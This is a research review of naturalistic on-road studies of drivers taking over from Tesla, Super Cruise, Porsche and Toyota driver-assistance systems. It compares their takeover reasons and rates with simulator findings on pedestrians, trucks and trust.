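*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) uses 739 driver-initiated takeovers from MIT's Advanced Vehicle Technology study, which records volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and data loggers. The drivers were 16 men, eight in Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight in Teslas with Autopilot, both Level 2 systems.

Nobody asked these drivers why they took over. A clustering algorithm sorted the takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds.

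| Type | What the car did after the takeover | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Kept to highway speed with little steering | 467 | 63% |
| Braking | Slowed sharply from highway speed | 171 | 23% |
| Accelerating | Sped up from a low speed | 54 | 7% |
| Evasive | Braked and steered sharply at a low speed | 32 | 4% |
| Right swerve (Autopilot only) | Steered hard to the right at a low speed | 14 | 2% |

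Half of the braking takeovers in the Teslas came less than a minute before the car left the highway. The last three types happened in slow traffic, close behind another vehicle. Yang and colleagues attribute most of them to something the automation had just done, such as braking hard or turning the wheel too far.

In this sample, 99% of the Super Cruise takeovers and 92% of the Autopilot takeovers happened on freeways or other highways, where pedestrians are rare. The researchers used software to find vehicles in the video, but only to estimate how close the car ahead was. They don't report how many takeovers involved a truck or a blocked lane.

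Other MIT studies have the same gap. In 2021, Gershon and colleagues sorted 428 disengagements among 14 Super Cruise drivers, including some that the car initiated, by whether the driver's reason concerned the route, a manoeuvre such as overtaking, or the immediate control of the car. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 non-critical, driver-initiated takeovers on highways. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing traffic. Both papers are about where drivers look and what they do with their hands, and by design they leave out the situations that simulator researchers stage.

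Hazards may make up a larger share of the takeovers that cars initiate. In Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement*, Super Cruise handed back control 265 times in 5,514 miles, about once every 21 miles, but in those cases the driver did not have to decide whether to take over.

### A spoken reason for every takeover

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), Porsche engineers asked drivers why they intervened. Company employees commuted for a week in one of two test cars and recorded a voice note after each intervention. The 17 drivers with usable data covered 4,334 km, mostly on rural roads, and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes.

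The car had a Level 1 system, which controlled only speed. It slowed for bends, speed limits and vehicles ahead, but not for red lights or crossing traffic. Schwager and colleagues gave each driver equal weight so that drivers with long commutes would not dominate the results.

| Reason for intervening | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Personal preference, mostly about speed | 53.7% |
| Traffic that the system could not handle | 27.7% |
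| Wrong information from a sensor or map | 12.3% |
| Other, accidental or unknown | 6.0% |

Drivers most often wanted a different speed on a straight road, usually slightly above the limit. This matches the simulator study by Ma and Zhang, where some drivers took over on an empty road to go faster. But Schwager and colleagues counted a tap on the speed lever as an intervention. Taps on straight roads account for about a fifth of the total, and they are not takeovers because the car keeps controlling its speed.

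The study has no separate category for pedestrians. Interventions for pedestrians crossing in front of the car are probably in the traffic group, where nearly half of the interventions were braking to give way. The system ignored crossing traffic, so these drivers had to brake no matter how much they trusted it. Vehicles that the car failed to detect account for about 3% of all interventions, and the study does not separate trucks from cars.

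Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system (correlation −0.60). The correlation was significant for interventions in situations the system was designed to handle, but weaker (about −0.3) and not significant for those in other situations. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are more forgiving when they have to intervene in situations the system was not designed for. That is plausible, but with only 17 drivers, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

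### Pedestrians, parked cars and trucks in town

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta extended Level 2 driving from highways to city streets, where pedestrians and parked cars are common. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports Zoom interviews with 103 Tesla users, 82% of whom had used both FSD Beta and Autopilot. The participants were recruited through online Tesla communities, 91% were male, and nearly a third were engineers, so they probably knew the system better than most drivers and were more enthusiastic about it.

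*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024), a later analysis of the same interviews, reports how often each reason came up. Turning came up most often, with 186 mentions, followed by objects and events (149) and an expected failure of the automation (138). Objects and events include pedestrians and other vehicles as well as potholes, parked cars, roadworks and railway crossings, so the counts don't show whether pedestrians prompt more takeovers than obstacles.

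These figures count mentions, not takeovers. A program produced them by searching for a word for the reason within ten words of a word for switching off. It found only two mentions of embarrassment, although Nordhoff and De Winter quote five drivers on the subject, so it evidently missed some. It may also have counted others wrongly, since drivers often say that they "turn off" the system.

The drivers' descriptions are more useful than the counts. One reported that the car "tried to hit a woman in the crosswalk" as it turned right. Another did not trust it near children or dog walkers because it passed too close to them. A third switched it off before driving through areas with many turns and pedestrians, because they felt that testing the software was not worth risking someone's life. These accounts fit the pedestrian's high rank in the Virginia experiment.

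Drivers can take over near pedestrians to avoid embarrassment as well as out of fear. One driver saw a woman and her dog at a corner and took over, although she thought the car probably wouldn't hit them. She expected the car to turn badly and did not want to look foolish. Simulated pedestrians can't judge a driver, so a simulator probably leaves out much of this motive.

Drivers mentioned trucks mainly when the truck did something wrong. One had seen 18-wheelers cross the line four times in one day. Another braked when a truck with a long flatbed trailer began to move into his lane and the car did not react. This is consistent with the Virginia result, since the simulated truck never left its lane.

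One driver described a dilemma like the one at the zebra crossing when vehicles ahead slow down quickly. His car brakes later than he would, so he has to decide whether to wait or brake himself. He brakes about 80% of the time, although he said, "I'm pretty sure it would stop". A researcher who saw only the takeover might conclude that he expected a crash.

Tesla released new versions of the software often, and some drivers stopped using it after a bad update, so how often they took over is a poor guide to city-street systems in 2026. Their reasons for taking over are likely to stay relevant longer, because drivers will face the same situation in any car that brakes later than they would.

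### Trust and risk in a production car

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla near Rotterdam, with and without its driving support. The 83 km route included quiet and busy highways and a winding road with one narrow lane in each direction. An experimenter asked for a trust rating every 40 seconds.

The Toyota drivers' average trust in the automation was 65% of the scale, and their perceived risk was 36%. They overruled the lane-centring function 3.1 times a minute, but neither these conflicts nor the type of road affected their trust. In the simulator studies, trust rose and fell with incidents, but those studies used staged hazards or failures, while the Toyota drivers met ordinary traffic. Drivers who steer against the Toyota's lane centring are also not correcting a failure, because the system can't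 keep the car in its lane without their help.

Drivers also rated their trust in the situation as a whole about 8 points higher than their trust in the automation. Stapel and colleagues think the difference reflects drivers' confidence in themselves. That would fit the idea that drivers compare the car with their own driving before they take over, but the study did not measure self-confidence in each situation. All but one of the drivers encountered the three types of road in the same order, so growing familiarity could have hidden an effect of the road.

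The interviews with Tesla users give another reason to be cautious about trust ratings. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, found that the factors drivers mentioned were more strongly associated with feeling safe than with trusting the automation. If the same is true when a hazard appears, a driver's perceived risk may predict a takeover better than her trust does.

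After a scare, some Tesla drivers avoided the automation for much longer than an experiment lasts. One driver did not use the system for about a month after the car braked suddenly from 80 to 40 mph with an empty road ahead. Simulator drivers went back to the automation almost at once and regained their trust within minutes.

### Rates that differ more than a hundredfold

The road studies give very different answers to how often drivers intervene.

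| Study | What counted as an intervention | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least 10 seconds of manual driving after at least 10 seconds of automation | About 1 |
| Schwager and colleagues | Any pedal press, cancellation or change of set speed | About 36 |
| Stapel and colleagues (Toyota) | Steering against the lane-centring function | About 190 |

The studies counted different actions as takeovers, so the 190-fold difference in rates between the first and last does not measure how much more nervous drivers were. Yang and colleagues' rule excludes a quick dab on the pedal. Schwager and colleagues also told their drivers to use the system as much as possible and to hand back control after each intervention, which creates more occasions for the next one.

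The design of the car also affects how many takeovers are counted. In Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, drivers could correct the steering of their BMWs without switching off the automation, while in the Teslas the same correction ended automated steering. IIHS, a US insurance-industry research institute, reports in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that drivers whose cars allow such corrections were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. This may be because drivers are reluctant to step in if they then have to switch the system back on.

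Even with an agreed definition, takeover counts don't show how likely drivers are to take over, because researchers usually don't record the hazards that drivers left to the car. Suppose that in one month a driver passes 200 people waiting at crossings and takes over 20 times, and meets 10 blocked lanes and takes over 8 times. Pedestrians account for more of her takeovers, but she takes over for 10% of the pedestrians and 80% of the blocked lanes. Any figure for kilometres per takeover on city streets has the same problem, whether it comes from a carmaker, a regulator or car owners.

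Drivers also choose where to use the automation. Stapel, Happee and colleagues gave instrumented cars to drivers new to Level 2 and analysed ten of the drivers. On highways, the automation was on 63% of the time in the Teslas and 57% in the BMWs, but on roads with limits below 70 km/h it was on less than 8% of the time. In the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior*, 30 trained commuters used Level 2 more than 70% of the time over six to eight weeks, but less when driving was more demanding. The 120 drivers in NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* covered 216,585 miles in borrowed cars and had both steering and speed automation on for about a third of that distance.

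This choice removes many cautious drivers from the data before any hazard appears. In an invented example, 100 drivers approach a crossing in town and 8 of them have the automation on. Two of the 8 take over, so the takeover likelihood is 25%. If a simulator started all 100 under automated control, and half of the other 92 also took over, the likelihood would be 48%, even though the pedestrian would be just as dangerous.

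### What carries over from the simulator

A simulator has absolute validity if it reproduces the numbers measured on the road, and relative validity if it reproduces the direction of an effect, such as more takeovers at short gaps than at long ones. A simulator can easily have relative validity without absolute validity.

Direct comparisons between simulators and real roads mostly measure how quickly drivers take over. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and colleagues in which drivers responded faster on the road than drivers in simulators had. They also cite road studies in which drivers responded faster over several rides. Times from a single simulator session may therefore overestimate how long an experienced driver takes. But drivers may need at least 15 seconds after taking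 over to watch the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving, so a fast takeover doesn't prove that a driver is ready.

Measurements that work in a simulator can be difficult to use on real roads. In the Toyota study, Delft researchers gave drivers a thumb sensor to squeeze harder as they felt more at risk. The sensor had worked in a simulator experiment by He and colleagues with 25 people. On the road, half of the 30 drivers sometimes forgot to press it, half sometimes pressed late, and only 8 reported no difficulty. Skin conductance, the clearest of the bodily signals, stood out in fewer than half of the risky events.

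Evidence from real roads gives some indirect support for the order of the three Virginia incidents. Tesla users were wary near pedestrians, and the Toyota drivers were comfortable using the automation on the winding road, where they presumably passed oncoming vehicles. But there is no good evidence on whether pedestrians prompt more takeovers than obstacles. The broader finding that drivers step in more when they feel less safe is more likely to hold on real roads, since it appears in simulators, in drivers' own accounts on a real road, and in where drivers choose to use the automation.

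The simulator percentages probably won't carry over to real roads. Real danger should make drivers quicker to step in, but the most cautious drivers will often have switched the automation off already, and it is not clear which effect is larger. On real roads, few drivers get an alarm for every hazard as the Virginia drivers did, and other road users can honk at them. When Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams, the assessors kept watching the road although they were allowed to look away. One theme in their comments was the need to step in to keep traffic moving, which none of the three Virginia incidents tested.

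Simulator drivers are also usually new to the car. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), drivers said they had become complacent with Autopilot over time, while FSD Beta still needed constant supervision. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of a Volvo in which drivers were more likely to be distracted when using partial automation than when driving by hand, but only later in the trial. A 40-minute simulator session is too short for such a change to appear.
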